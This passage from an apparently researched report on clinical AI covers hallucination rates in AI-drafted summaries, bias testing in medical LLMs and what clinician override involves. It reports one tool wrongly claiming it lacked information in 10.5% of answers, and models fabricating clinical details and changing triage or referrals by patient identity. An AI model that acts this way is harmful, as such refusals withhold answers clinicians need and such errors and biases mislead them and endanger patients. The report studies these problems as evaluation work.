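| TechTarget, on the Stanford discharge pilot | 100 summaries | In 2% of summaries; inaccuracies in 20% | In 25% of summaries |
| Yesil Science, on IP Insights | 40,452 content units in 671 summaries | 11.79% of units | No rate given; the tool read 5.8% of notes on average |
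| Kornblith | 100 summaries | In 42% of summaries; inaccuracies in 10% | In 47% of summaries |

Stanford's ChatEHR averages 0.73 hallucinations per summary, while doctors found any in only 2% of summaries from Stanford's discharge tool. The discharge tool may well be better, since it does one fixed task with a reasoning model, while ChatEHR users can ask for anything. But the errors were also counted differently, and neither method gives a reliable true rate. Software checked every claim in the ChatEHR summaries, whereas the doctors in the discharge tool's pilot reported what they noticed while working.

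For ChatEHR, "hallucination" means a claim with no support in the record, and "inaccuracy" means one that contradicts it. The definition used for drafted notes would count both as hallucinations, for an average of 2.33 per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one. A manual review of earlier summaries found that most errors were events in the wrong order, mixed-up numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or misunderstandings of the overall care plan. Judging by the sample, Stanford users requested roughly 7,100 summaries in the first 12 weeks after launch, which would have contained about 16,500 such errors. The study didn't grade how serious the errors were.

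Some tools fail before they reach routine use. In an earlier Stanford pilot of shift summaries for nurses, only one draft in eight was usable.

### The 12% figure

The researchers' software broke each IP Insights summary into about 60 small factual statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. The 12% in the headline is therefore the share of statements flagged, not the share of summaries with a hallucination. An average summary had about seven flagged statements, so a summary with none may be quite rare.

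The detector can be wrong. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and validated it on another five, where it agreed with doctors on 96.95% of 295 statements and disagreed on nine. Assuming the same pattern held in the main sample, the true rate would be just under 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed errors. Five summaries are too few to tell which is closer. Yesil Science calls the flagged statements fabricated, which may be too strong, since many could be distortions like the ones at Stanford.

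The tool's omissions are harder to measure. It read 5.8% of the notes, but that figure doesn't show how much information it missed, because hospital notes repeat one another and recent ones often include the older history. According to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, Epic's chart summary tool can take in at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters. If IP Insights has the same limit, that would explain much of the low coverage. The tool would then miss anything recorded only in an older note, such as a lung nodule on last year's scan, and comparing the summary with the notes it did read wouldn't reveal the omission.

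The summaries were also inconsistent. When the tool regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

Nearly all of the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, but only 46.1% used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. Nearly half (45.9%) felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. That seems worrying for a tool with about seven flagged statements per summary, although Yesil Science interprets the figure as a sign of scepticism.

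### Messages and answers to clinical questions

For draft replies to patients' messages, AHRQ cites a hallucination rate of 6% and a severe risk of harm in 7.1% of drafts. The second figure can be higher because the two come from different studies and because a draft can be dangerous without containing a hallucination, for example if it advises a patient with chest pain to wait for a routine appointment.

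The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, uses its AI Airlock programme to work through regulatory problems with real products. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a February 2025 workshop on hallucinations. The case study was SmartGuideline, a tool from AutoMedica that uses RAG to answer doctors' questions from national guidelines and is meant to decline when it finds nothing relevant.

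Reviewers checked every answer by hand and found no major hallucinations in 333 answers from SmartGuideline, compared with six in 80 (7.5%) from GPT-4o without retrieval. However, SmartGuideline wrongly reported lacking the information in 35 cases (10.5%), which GPT-4o never did. SmartGuideline's combined failure rate was therefore slightly higher, but its failures were safer because a doctor can see that the tool has declined to answer and look up the guideline. The developers later revised SmartGuideline to reduce these refusals.

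Finding no major hallucinations in 333 answers is a good result, but it is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The published comparison doesn't count minor hallucinations.

The workshop's conclusions are not formal MHRA policy. Some participants proposed sorting uses of LLMs into three tiers:

- "No-go areas", where errors could be severe and an LLM should never work without human oversight.
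- "Caution zones", including clinical notes and summaries, which need close human monitoring.
- "Safe zones", such as administration, research support and patient engagement.

The participants put patient engagement in the lowest tier, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.1% figure for message drafts unless they meant only tasks like appointment reminders.

The group also wanted manufacturers to have defined limits on hallucination rates, perhaps set before approval, and to monitor the rates afterwards. Any such limit would have to specify the unit, because a scribe with hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences would meet a 2% limit per sentence but far exceed a 2% limit per note.

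### Notes written by people

Doctors' own notes are a poor gold standard. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note, and they report that their best prompts did better. But they compare only the major errors in their AI notes with all the errors in the human ones. With minor omissions included, their two best versions left out 3.4 and 2.2 items per note, which is much closer to the human average of four. Different people also counted the omissions in the human and AI notes.

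For a more direct comparison, their study also had clinicians write notes from transcripts. These notes had slightly more hallucinations than the LLM's but fewer omissions. *Clinical Text Summarization*, a 2023 preprint, also found that LLMs adapted to the task made things up less often than human experts. Omissions are common in existing practice too. Earlier research cited in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found them in every presentation of an intensive care patient.

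In two hospital comparisons, reviewers found doctors' notes and summaries more accurate than those written by AI. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared notes for handing patients over from the emergency department. Doctors' notes averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and 4.50 for safety, while the LLM's averaged 4.52 and 4.06. The second comparison covered 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the doctors' summaries, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

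On balance, AI drafts seem about as likely as human notes to contain invented details when the task is simply to turn a transcript into a note, but they seem worse than human notes when the model has to work from a hospital record. Few of these studies compare signed notes that began as AI drafts with signed notes that didn't, which is the comparison that matters most for patients.

### Harm to patients

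None of the studies above followed patients to find out whether an error in an AI draft had harmed them. *AI Scribes in Health Care*, a 2025 review, describes the effect of scribes on clinical outcomes as a major unexamined area. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety.

The available evidence on harm is mostly doctors' opinions about what could have happened. In the emergency department study, errors averaged 0.57 for potential harm on a scale up to 7, and only three could have caused permanent harm or worse. In the Stanford discharge pilot, doctors saw no potential for harm in 88% of the summaries they assessed. They feared moderate harm in one case, but reviewers later judged that it posed no risk.

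These results are reassuring about typical errors but provide little information about rare disasters. Even if none of the 100 summaries in the pilot led to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 3%. Incident reports can't yet provide the missing information because, according to the MHRA workshop, many UK clinicians may not know that they can use the Yellow Card scheme to report problems with software and AI as well as side effects of medicines.

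Small error rates matter because so many hospitals now use these tools. Epic says 85% of its customers use its generative AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. If one AI-drafted document in 10,000 led to harm, these studies would probably not detect it, but about 100 patients would be harmed for every million documents.

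## How is bias measured and reduced, and do the methods work?

The most effective bias remedy was changing what a model predicts, which cut the bias in one widely used program by 86% on one measure. Other remedies do less, or help one model but harm another. Reducing bias is difficult partly because "unbiased" has several reasonable meanings, and a tool usually can't satisfy all of them at once.

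### Where bias enters

The most familiar source of bias is unrepresentative training data. A model tends to do worse on patients who are rare in the data because it has fewer examples to learn from. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a non-medical example, commercial software that guessed people's sex from photographs. It was wrong for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men and for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A tool that detects skin cancer could fail in the same way if its developers trained it mostly on pale skin.

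A model with plenty of data can also predict the wrong thing, as the spending-based program did by using spending as a proxy for health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed the effect at one large academic hospital. Patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a scheme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Spending had looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of accuracy, which helps explain why the problem lasted.

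Unequal measurement is harder to spot because the error is already in the patient's record. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, tend to read too high on dark skin. A 2020 comparison with blood tests found that they missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Any model that uses those readings will underestimate how ill some Black patients are.

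The diagnoses used to train and test a model can be biased. If doctors at a hospital often miss heart attacks in women, its records will list some of those women as healthy. A model trained on the records will make the same mistake, and a test on the same records will score it as correct. Subgroup testing can't reveal the errors unless somebody checks the diagnoses.

LLMs can also pick up stereotypes from text. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) had models sort words such as "adherent" and "resistant" between two groups of patients. GPT-4o scored 0.997 for linking African American patients with non-compliance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no stereotype. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine models on cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, and found that stigmatising language in patients' notes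 skewed the models' decisions.

### Three measures that conflict

For a predictive model, testers usually compare groups on one or more of these:

- **Sensitivity**: of the patients who have the condition, the share the model flags.
- **False-positive rate**: of the patients who don't have it, the share the model flags anyway.
- **Calibration**: whether a given score means the same risk in each group. If a model gives 100 women and 100 men a 20% risk, about 20 of each should fall ill.

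When a model only gives a yes-or-no alert, calibration comes down to positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. A model that gives a range of scores can be calibrated and still have unequal PPVs between patient groups at a particular alert threshold.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that these measures conflict. The paper examined a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labeled high-risk. Its developer replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants in the data and 39% for White defendants.

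Her formula links the false-positive rate (FPR) to the prevalence of the condition, p:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a model has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in two groups with different prevalence, its false-positive rates must differ. Suppose a sepsis model has 80% sensitivity and 50% PPV in both groups. Each group then has as many false positives as true positives, so the group with more sepsis has more false positives among fewer patients without sepsis, and therefore a higher false-positive rate.

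| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Correct alerts (80% of those with sepsis) | 160 | 80 |
| False alerts (half of all alerts) | 160 | 80 |
| Patients without sepsis | 800 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 160 ÷ 800 = 20% | 80 ÷ 900 = 8.9% |

A healthy patient in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alert as one in group B, although the model is equally sensitive in both groups and its alerts are equally likely to be correct. If the hospital requires a 20% false-positive rate for both groups and keeps sensitivity at 80%, group B gets 180 false alerts and 80 correct ones. Only 31% of group B's alerts are then correct, and nurses might reasonably start to ignore them.

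The conflict disappears if prevalence is the same in both groups or the model makes no mistakes, and neither is common in medicine. A hospital therefore has to decide which inequality matters most. Equal sensitivity is a sensible priority for sepsis, where a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm leads only to a blood test. False positives matter more if an alert leads to a risky biopsy. Calibration matters most when doctors use the score itself to weigh a treatment.

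*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false-positive rate can fall without any improvement in the decisions. If the hospital in the table began screening another 900 healthy people from group B, none of whom set off an alert, that group's rate would drop from 8.9% to 4.4% with no change in anyone's care. In some circumstances, making the predictions for a group worse can also lower its false-positive rate.

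### Correcting a predictive model

Changing the target worked well for the spending-based program. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted health. That version cut the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The new target required data on patients' chronic conditions as well as their bills, and the developers could get both. Changing the target removes the cause of the bias, but developers can only do this once someone notices that the target is wrong.

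Developers can make unrepresentative data more balanced by collecting more from under-represented patients, but this is slow and expensive. Reweighting the existing data is cheaper. If a developer has records for 9,000 White patients and 1,000 Black patients, counting each Black patient's record nine times gives the two groups equal influence in training. But this adds no new information, and the model may learn patterns specific to those 1,000 people. Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels, and any in the Black patients' records are counted nine times too.

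Developers can also build a fairness constraint into training. A model normally learns by minimising its prediction error. With a constraint, it minimises something like this:

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups)

The developer chooses λ, and a larger value penalizes the gap more heavily. But a model can close the gap by getting worse for the group it served better. In 2021, Stanford researchers tested penalties on differences between groups' predictions across several health databases and outcomes, and found that the penalties nearly always worsened performance within the groups. Equal sensitivity is of little use to a hospital if the model achieves it by missing more cases in one group.

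Setting a separate decision threshold for each group can narrow gaps in error rates without retraining the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and two groups, in which 50% of group A and 30% of group B have the outcome. With a single threshold of 0.50, the model misses 28.2% of the cases in group A and 52.6% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 cuts its missed cases to 26.6% but raises its false-positive rate from 9.3% to 26.9%, close to group A's 26.7%.

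Making both error rates nearly equal across the groups lowers group B's PPV, the share of alerts that are correct, from 68.5% to about 54% by Chouldechova's formula. Two patients with the same 40% risk are also treated differently, because only the one in group B triggers an alert. Some people will find that unfair, and the method requires the software to have data on each patient's group.

Any of these corrections may fail at another hospital. Sepsis may be more common there, the laboratory may use different equipment, and a group that was small at the first hospital may be the majority at the second. In a 2024 study of medical images, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could make models fair at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but that fairness often didn't carry over to new hospitals. The models that did best at new hospitals tended to be those that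 encoded the least information about patients' demographics.

LLMs may perform somewhat better in new settings. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that LLMs handled shifted or missing data in emergency triage better than conventional machine learning did. This finding concerns overall performance, so it doesn't show that fairness also carries over to new settings. A hospital that buys a model corrected for bias still needs to test it on its own patients, and the national survey shows that many hospitals test only some of their models.

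### Should race or sex be an input?

The case for including them is simplest for sex. Suppose a disease affects 20% of women and 10% of men, and nothing else in the record helps predict it. A model that includes sex gives the right risk for each group. Without sex, and with equal numbers of women and men, the model gives everyone a risk of 15%, so it is miscalibrated for both groups, too low for women and too high for men.

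Adding race to a model can statistically improve its predictions, because race correlates with income, housing, exposure to pollution and the quality of earlier care. Critics object that race is a crude stand-in for these factors and for ancestry. If earlier patients of one race did badly because they were neglected, the model may also lower the estimated chance of benefit for later patients of that race, which could become a reason to treat them less.

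The best-known test of removing race from a clinical formula comes from kidney medicine. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A formula widely used by US laboratories raised the result by about 16% if the patient was Black. This made Black patients' kidneys look healthier and could delay their referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. In 2021 a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a formula without race.

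The new formula changed the error without eliminating it. In its developers' tests, the old formula overestimated kidney function in Black patients by about 4 units, on a scale where a healthy young adult scores around 100, and was nearly right for everyone else. The new one underestimates it by about 4 units in Black patients and overestimates it by about 4 in others. The change probably still helps overall, since the old error delayed care for a group that already got less of it. But an underestimate has drawbacks too, such as a lower dose of a cancer drug than the patient could tolerate. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate and narrows the gap between groups.

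A reasonable general rule, then, is to find out what race is standing in for and measure that instead. Models should usually keep sex as an input where biology plausibly matters, provided the developer tests them on men and women separately. Removing race doesn't guarantee fairness, since the spending-based program was unfair even though it never used race. Hospitals still need to record race and sex to test models on each subgroup.

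### Changing only the patient's identity

An LLM that gives advice often has no risk score to calibrate, so researchers test it for bias by changing only one detail of a case, such as the patient's race, sex or income, and comparing the answers.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest test of this kind. Nine LLMs answered questions about 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, producing more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models advised CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups.

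GPT-5 did no better when Omar and colleagues gave it 500 of these emergency cases with the same 32 labels, plus a version with no label. They asked it about urgency, further tests, level of treatment and mental health. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it advised a mental health assessment in 100% of cases, compared with 41–73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. It's hard to see why every patient in these groups should need one, even for a sprained ankle, though higher rates of depression might justify somewhat more screening.

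*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese LLMs and found that Qwen's answers suggested women needed less pain medication. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) report 10–20% more errors on equity-related tasks when they changed the patient's demographics. They work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical AI.

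The best evidence against racial and sex bias in language models comes from pain treatment, where human bias is well documented. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them through the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Every difference in rated pain was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale.

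The opioid results are less conclusive, because the data in the first of the paper's two experiments couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient. The same White man got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration.

These findings are compatible, since a model can treat Black and White patients alike for pain and still send too many gay patients for mental health assessments. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit in which models harmfully changed the priority of patients because of psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not because of race, language or insurance. So a hospital can't treat a good result on race as evidence about homelessness, or a good result on pain as evidence about triage.

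### Telling bias from noise

LLMs often give different answers when nothing about the patient has changed. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work through 16 invented cases ten times each. On average, its action differed between two runs of the same case 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

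This matters because many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when the patient's identity does. Some of those flips would have happened anyway. For a yes-or-no decision, the paper gives the expected rate as

flip rate = instability floor + δ²

where the floor is how often the model disagrees with itself (averaged over the two identities) and δ is the difference in how likely each identity is to get a yes.

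Real bias is hard to see in the flip rate because the rate exceeds its floor by only the square of the difference between groups. Suppose a model calls a case urgent 60% of the time for a man and 50% of the time for a woman. Its answers would differ 49% of the time on average between repeated runs on the same patient (the floor), and 50% of the time when the patient's sex is changed (the flip rate). The ten-point difference adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, so an auditor comparing the two rates would probably conclude that the model was fair.

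The direction of the flips shows the bias. Only the man's case is rated urgent in 30% of pairs (0.6 × 0.5), and only the woman's is in 20% (0.5 × 0.4). With no bias, those shares would be equal.

For example, the triage audit by Young and Matthews used real records of emergency visits to a Boston hospital to make 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Five LLMs then assigned each case one of five levels of urgency. DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned different levels to the two cases in 12.0% of pairs. These differences put the woman at a disadvantage 2.15 times as often as the man. For chest pain, 91 differences disadvantaged the woman and ten disadvantaged the man.

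When the researchers removed the patient's name, age and sex, DeepSeek's bias disappeared and the ratio fell to exactly 1.00, but the flip rate didn't reflect this, staying almost unchanged at 11.9%. The remaining flips were presumably noise, because without those details the two versions of a case should be practically the same text.

Checking calibration also failed to reveal DeepSeek's tendency to rate women as less urgent than otherwise identical men. At each urgency level the model assigned, the shares of men and women later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

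A low flip rate can also mean that a model is insensitive to patient details in general. In the pain study, one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave each case a single fixed pain rating whoever the patient was. Those ratings showed no bias, but they couldn't distinguish between patients with the same condition.

### Do prompts, blinding and reviewers help?

The simplest remedy for bias in an LLM is to instruct it to be fair. Another is blinding, or removing identifying details from the case before giving it to the model. The table shows the results of each in the triage audit. Each cell gives the flip rate as a percentage, followed by the ratio of flips against women to flips against men, where 1.00 means the two are equal.

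| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7%, 1.34 | 11.7%, 1.10 | 0.5%, 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0%, 2.15 | 11.3%, 2.12 | 11.9%, 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9%, 1.11 | 38.1%, 0.80 | 4.8%, 0.99 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7%, 0.92 | 34.3%, 1.05 | 13.5%, 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8%, 0.92 | 48.9%, 0.96 | 63.5%, 0.99 |

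The fairness instruction helped Gemini, did almost nothing for DeepSeek, and made GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral far less consistent. GPT-4.1 Nano also went from roughly balanced to biased against men.

Blinding worked better, bringing the ratio to 1.00 for DeepSeek. Gemini's ratio was 1.22, but blinding left it with too few flips for that figure to mean much. Blinding also reduced accuracy, partly because it hid age, which is clinically useful. Agreement with the urgency levels assigned by hospital staff, where 1 is perfect, fell only slightly for Gemini (from 0.598 to 0.584) but more for DeepSeek (from 0.535 to 0.446) and Nemotron (from 0.436 to 0.208).

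Blinding is also difficult outside an experiment. Real records contain clues such as a hysterectomy, a wife or a women's refuge, and removing them all would also remove some clinically relevant information.

Step-by-step reasoning helps against hallucinations, but here it reduced agreement with the staff for all five models and raised the flip rate for four. Gemini's flip rate stayed at 11.6%, but only because it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

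Oddly, changing only the name or only the sex in the audit altered about 19% of Gemini's answers, while changing both together altered 11.7%. Something else may have differed between those runs, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

A fairness instruction can also introduce errors. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, added one sentence about equity to medical exam questions and gave them to 47 models. The share of answers that added a demographic detail that was not in the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. Most of these additions were harmless remarks about populations, and about two-thirds were factually correct.

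In 2.4% of answers, however, the added detail changed the option the model chose, nearly always to a wrong one. In one case, a model correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis in a 40-year-old woman without the equity sentence. With it, the model factored in disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women" and switched to Hashimoto's thyroiditis. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.8% to 72.0%. The rate of added details ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the wording.

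Jia and colleagues report more encouraging results for a reviewer agent, a second model that checks the first one's answer for bias. A simple instruction to be impartial lowered the average stereotype score by 0.262 for GPT-4o and 0.237 for DeepSeek-V3. The reduction for DeepSeek-V3 wasn't statistically significant, although its score for patients' race fell from 0.945 to 0.048. When GPT-4o reviewed DeepSeek-V3's answers, the average score fell by 0.474 and bias decreased in 75% of the categories.

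These remedies were tested only on the word-sorting task, which is very different from making a treatment decision. The paper's results suggest that bias in word sorting doesn't reliably predict bias in decisions. Models showed strong stereotypes about socioeconomic status when sorting words (0.56) but little bias in decisions about it (0.12), while for religion the pattern was reversed (0.18 and 0.40).

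According to the abstract, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. But the odds ratios in the results are below 1, which the researchers interpret to mean that higher scores went with fewer such choices. Lowering the word-sorting score might therefore not help patients.

There are a few other options, all with thin evidence:

- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on the task. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept its answer after a demographic change 84% of the time before fine-tuning and 96% after. A medical model, MedGemma-27B-Text, managed only 25%, so training on medical text is clearly no guarantee of consistency.
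- **Similar past cases** in the prompt. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reports better accuracy and smaller gaps between groups at the same time, which shows that fairness doesn't always cost accuracy. The test used one model.
- **Retrieval**. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, suggest that agents which look up sources may reduce some explicit racial bias in diagnosis.
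- **Neutral rewriting**. *Artificial Intolerance* describes a method in which the model first rewrites a stigmatising note in neutral language and then makes its decision from the new version. The rewrite has to keep every clinical fact, so it carries the same risks of omission and hallucination as any other summary.

Safety instructions don't remove bias either. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, Esmaeilzadeh (2025) found 11.7% residual bias when the prompt told models to put safety first. The study had only 90 answers, 15 for each of six prompt styles, so the exact figure is unreliable.

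For now, a hospital should test an AI product and its prompts together. Adding a well-meant sentence to GPT-4.1 Nano's instructions nearly quadrupled its flip rate, and nothing in the sentence's wording suggested that it would.

### Why a clinician can rarely see it

A clinician sees only one version of each patient. If an LLM suggests a mental health assessment for a gay man with chest pain, the suggestion may look thoughtful. The doctor would need to know that the same model doesn't suggest it for a straight man with the same symptoms to recognise the bias. Feier and colleagues similarly say that such shifts may go unnoticed without systematic audits because they don't look like errors. Their human reviewers caught unjustified changes, including some that the automated judge missed, but they were specifically checking the effects of changing the demographics.

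Experience doesn't help a doctor much in spotting bias, because she sees too few cases. Suppose a sepsis model misses 15% of cases in one group and 30% in another, and each year she treats 15 patients with sepsis from the first group and five from the second. She can expect about two misses in the first group and one or two in the second, so the model looks fair to her.

An auditor would need about 120 patients with sepsis from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. At five a year, the doctor would need 24 years to see that many from the smaller group, and she would have to remember every miss. A small hospital has the same problem to a lesser degree and may need to pool its data with other hospitals.

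Human review doesn't seem to have done much to reduce bias in the spending-based program. The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who got background information and could recommend them for the scheme. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients made up 18.2% of the people in the scheme, compared with 17.7% of those the score selected automatically. Without the disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected automatically. The comparison is rough, since places were limited and doctors had other things to consider, but it gives little sign that doctors corrected the bias. They could see how ill their own patients were, but not that Black patients across the hospital were sicker than White patients with the same scores.

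Jia and colleagues nonetheless conclude that human judgement should remain "the ultimate safeguard" for equitable care. A clinician can reject output that is plainly prejudiced, such as a note that calls a patient non-compliant without evidence. But biases that show up only as a difference in rates between groups require subgroup testing, before launch and after each change to the model or its prompt.

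Clinician override can add bias, because clinicians have biases of their own. In research that Young and Matthews cite, half of the White medical students and trainee doctors surveyed held mistaken ideas about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. If nurses dismiss correct alerts more often for one group, even a fair model will lead to unequal care. A hospital can check for this by logging overrides and comparing, for each group, how often staff reject alerts and how often the rejected alerts were correct.

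## What does clinician override consist of, and what does the law require?

Clinician override can mean anything from deleting a word in a draft note to shutting down a tool across a whole hospital. As of December 2026, EU and US laws deal mostly with whether a clinician can override a tool, and few require anyone to check its output.

### Six forms of override

| Form | What the clinician must see | What she must know | What she must be allowed to do |
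|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | The draft beside its source | What happened to the patient | Change anything before signing |
| Rejecting a suggestion | The suggestion and the evidence for it | Enough medicine to reach her own view | Choose another option |
| Dismissing an alert | The alert and the values that set it off | The patient's condition now, and how often the alert is wrong | Close it and record why |
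| Approving before action | The exact action proposed | Whether it suits this patient | Refuse, or ask for more time |
| Reversing afterwards | A log of what the tool did and when | What has already followed from it | Cancel the action and warn anyone affected |
| Switching the tool off | Its errors across many patients | How staff will manage without it | Stop it for one patient or for everyone |

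A doctor editing an AI scribe's note can check it against her memory of the visit. If she is signing an AI-drafted discharge summary for a patient she first met that morning, she needs to check it against the chart.

Rejecting a suggestion can take much more work. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides the checking of AI advice into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the model claims, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and fits the patient. Only the first step can be as quick as following a link. The model's explanation is a poor substitute for these checks, because the model generates it too and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

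Doing nothing about an alert has the same effect as rejecting it. A nurse who closes a sepsis alert after examining the patient leaves the same log entry as one who closes it unread, unless staff must enter a reason. Even then, busy users may pick whichever reason is at the top of the list.

Approval before action matters most for AI agents. If nobody responds to a request, an agent that waits may delay care, but one that goes ahead after ten minutes has given the clinician only a chance to object. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles on systems in which several agents work together. One common proposal was to automate routine tasks and require approval for critical ones. They also warn that oversight can become a formality. Someone who gets 60 approval requests an hour has one minute for each, including the time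 to open the chart.

Reversal only helps if staff can undo the action in time. They can rebook a cancelled scan, and a pharmacy can stop a refill it hasn't handed over, but no one can undo a dose the patient has already swallowed.

Most clinicians can stop using a tool for their own patients, but few can switch it off for the whole hospital. A nurse who no longer trusts a sepsis model can close every alert she gets, but her colleagues on the next ward will still get alerts. To switch the model off, the hospital needs a named person with the authority to do so and another way of finding patients with sepsis.

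### What an override rate means

The override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that clinicians reject or correct. It depends on how often the tool is wrong, how many of its errors clinicians notice and how many correct outputs they reject. If clinicians reject every error they notice:

override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs rejected

Three very different tools can therefore have the same rate. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 outputs from each.

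| | Wrong outputs | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Tool B | 400 | 100 | 0 | 10% | 300 |
| Tool C | 20 | 2 | 98 | 10% | 18 |

A hospital that only counts overrides can't tell which of these three tools it has. Tool A's clinicians are doing a perfect job, Tool B is dangerous, and Tool C is very accurate, with nearly all of its overrides wrong.

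The same problem occurs with medication alerts. Prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions for decades. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

In 2018, Nanji and colleagues also examined whether overrides were appropriate. At a large US teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicates. About 60% of overrides were appropriate across the types of alert studied, but the share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and about 2% for suggestions to change a drug because of poor kidney function. This is a sign that the duplicate-drug alerts were mostly pointless and that clinicians were dismissing good advice about kidney function. The pointless alerts may have contributed to those dismissals.

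The pattern of overrides can give a hospital some clues about their cause. If everyone dismisses an alert at all hours, the problem is probably the alert. If the override rate rises towards the end of long shifts, tiredness is a likelier cause. Wide differences between doctors with similar patients suggest that they disagree clinically or that some aren't reading the alerts. A low rate can mean either that the tool is accurate or that staff have stopped paying attention. Someone has to review a sample of both accepted and rejected outputs to find out which.

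Published rates for AI tools vary widely, partly because "override" means something different for each:

- **Scribe notes.** In the University of California, Davis, test, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words.
- **Replies to patients.** In a 2023 pilot at Stanford, clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts. The other 80% includes drafts they disliked and drafts they never looked at.
- **Sepsis alerts.** In a 2022 study of a machine-learning system at five hospitals, clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated.
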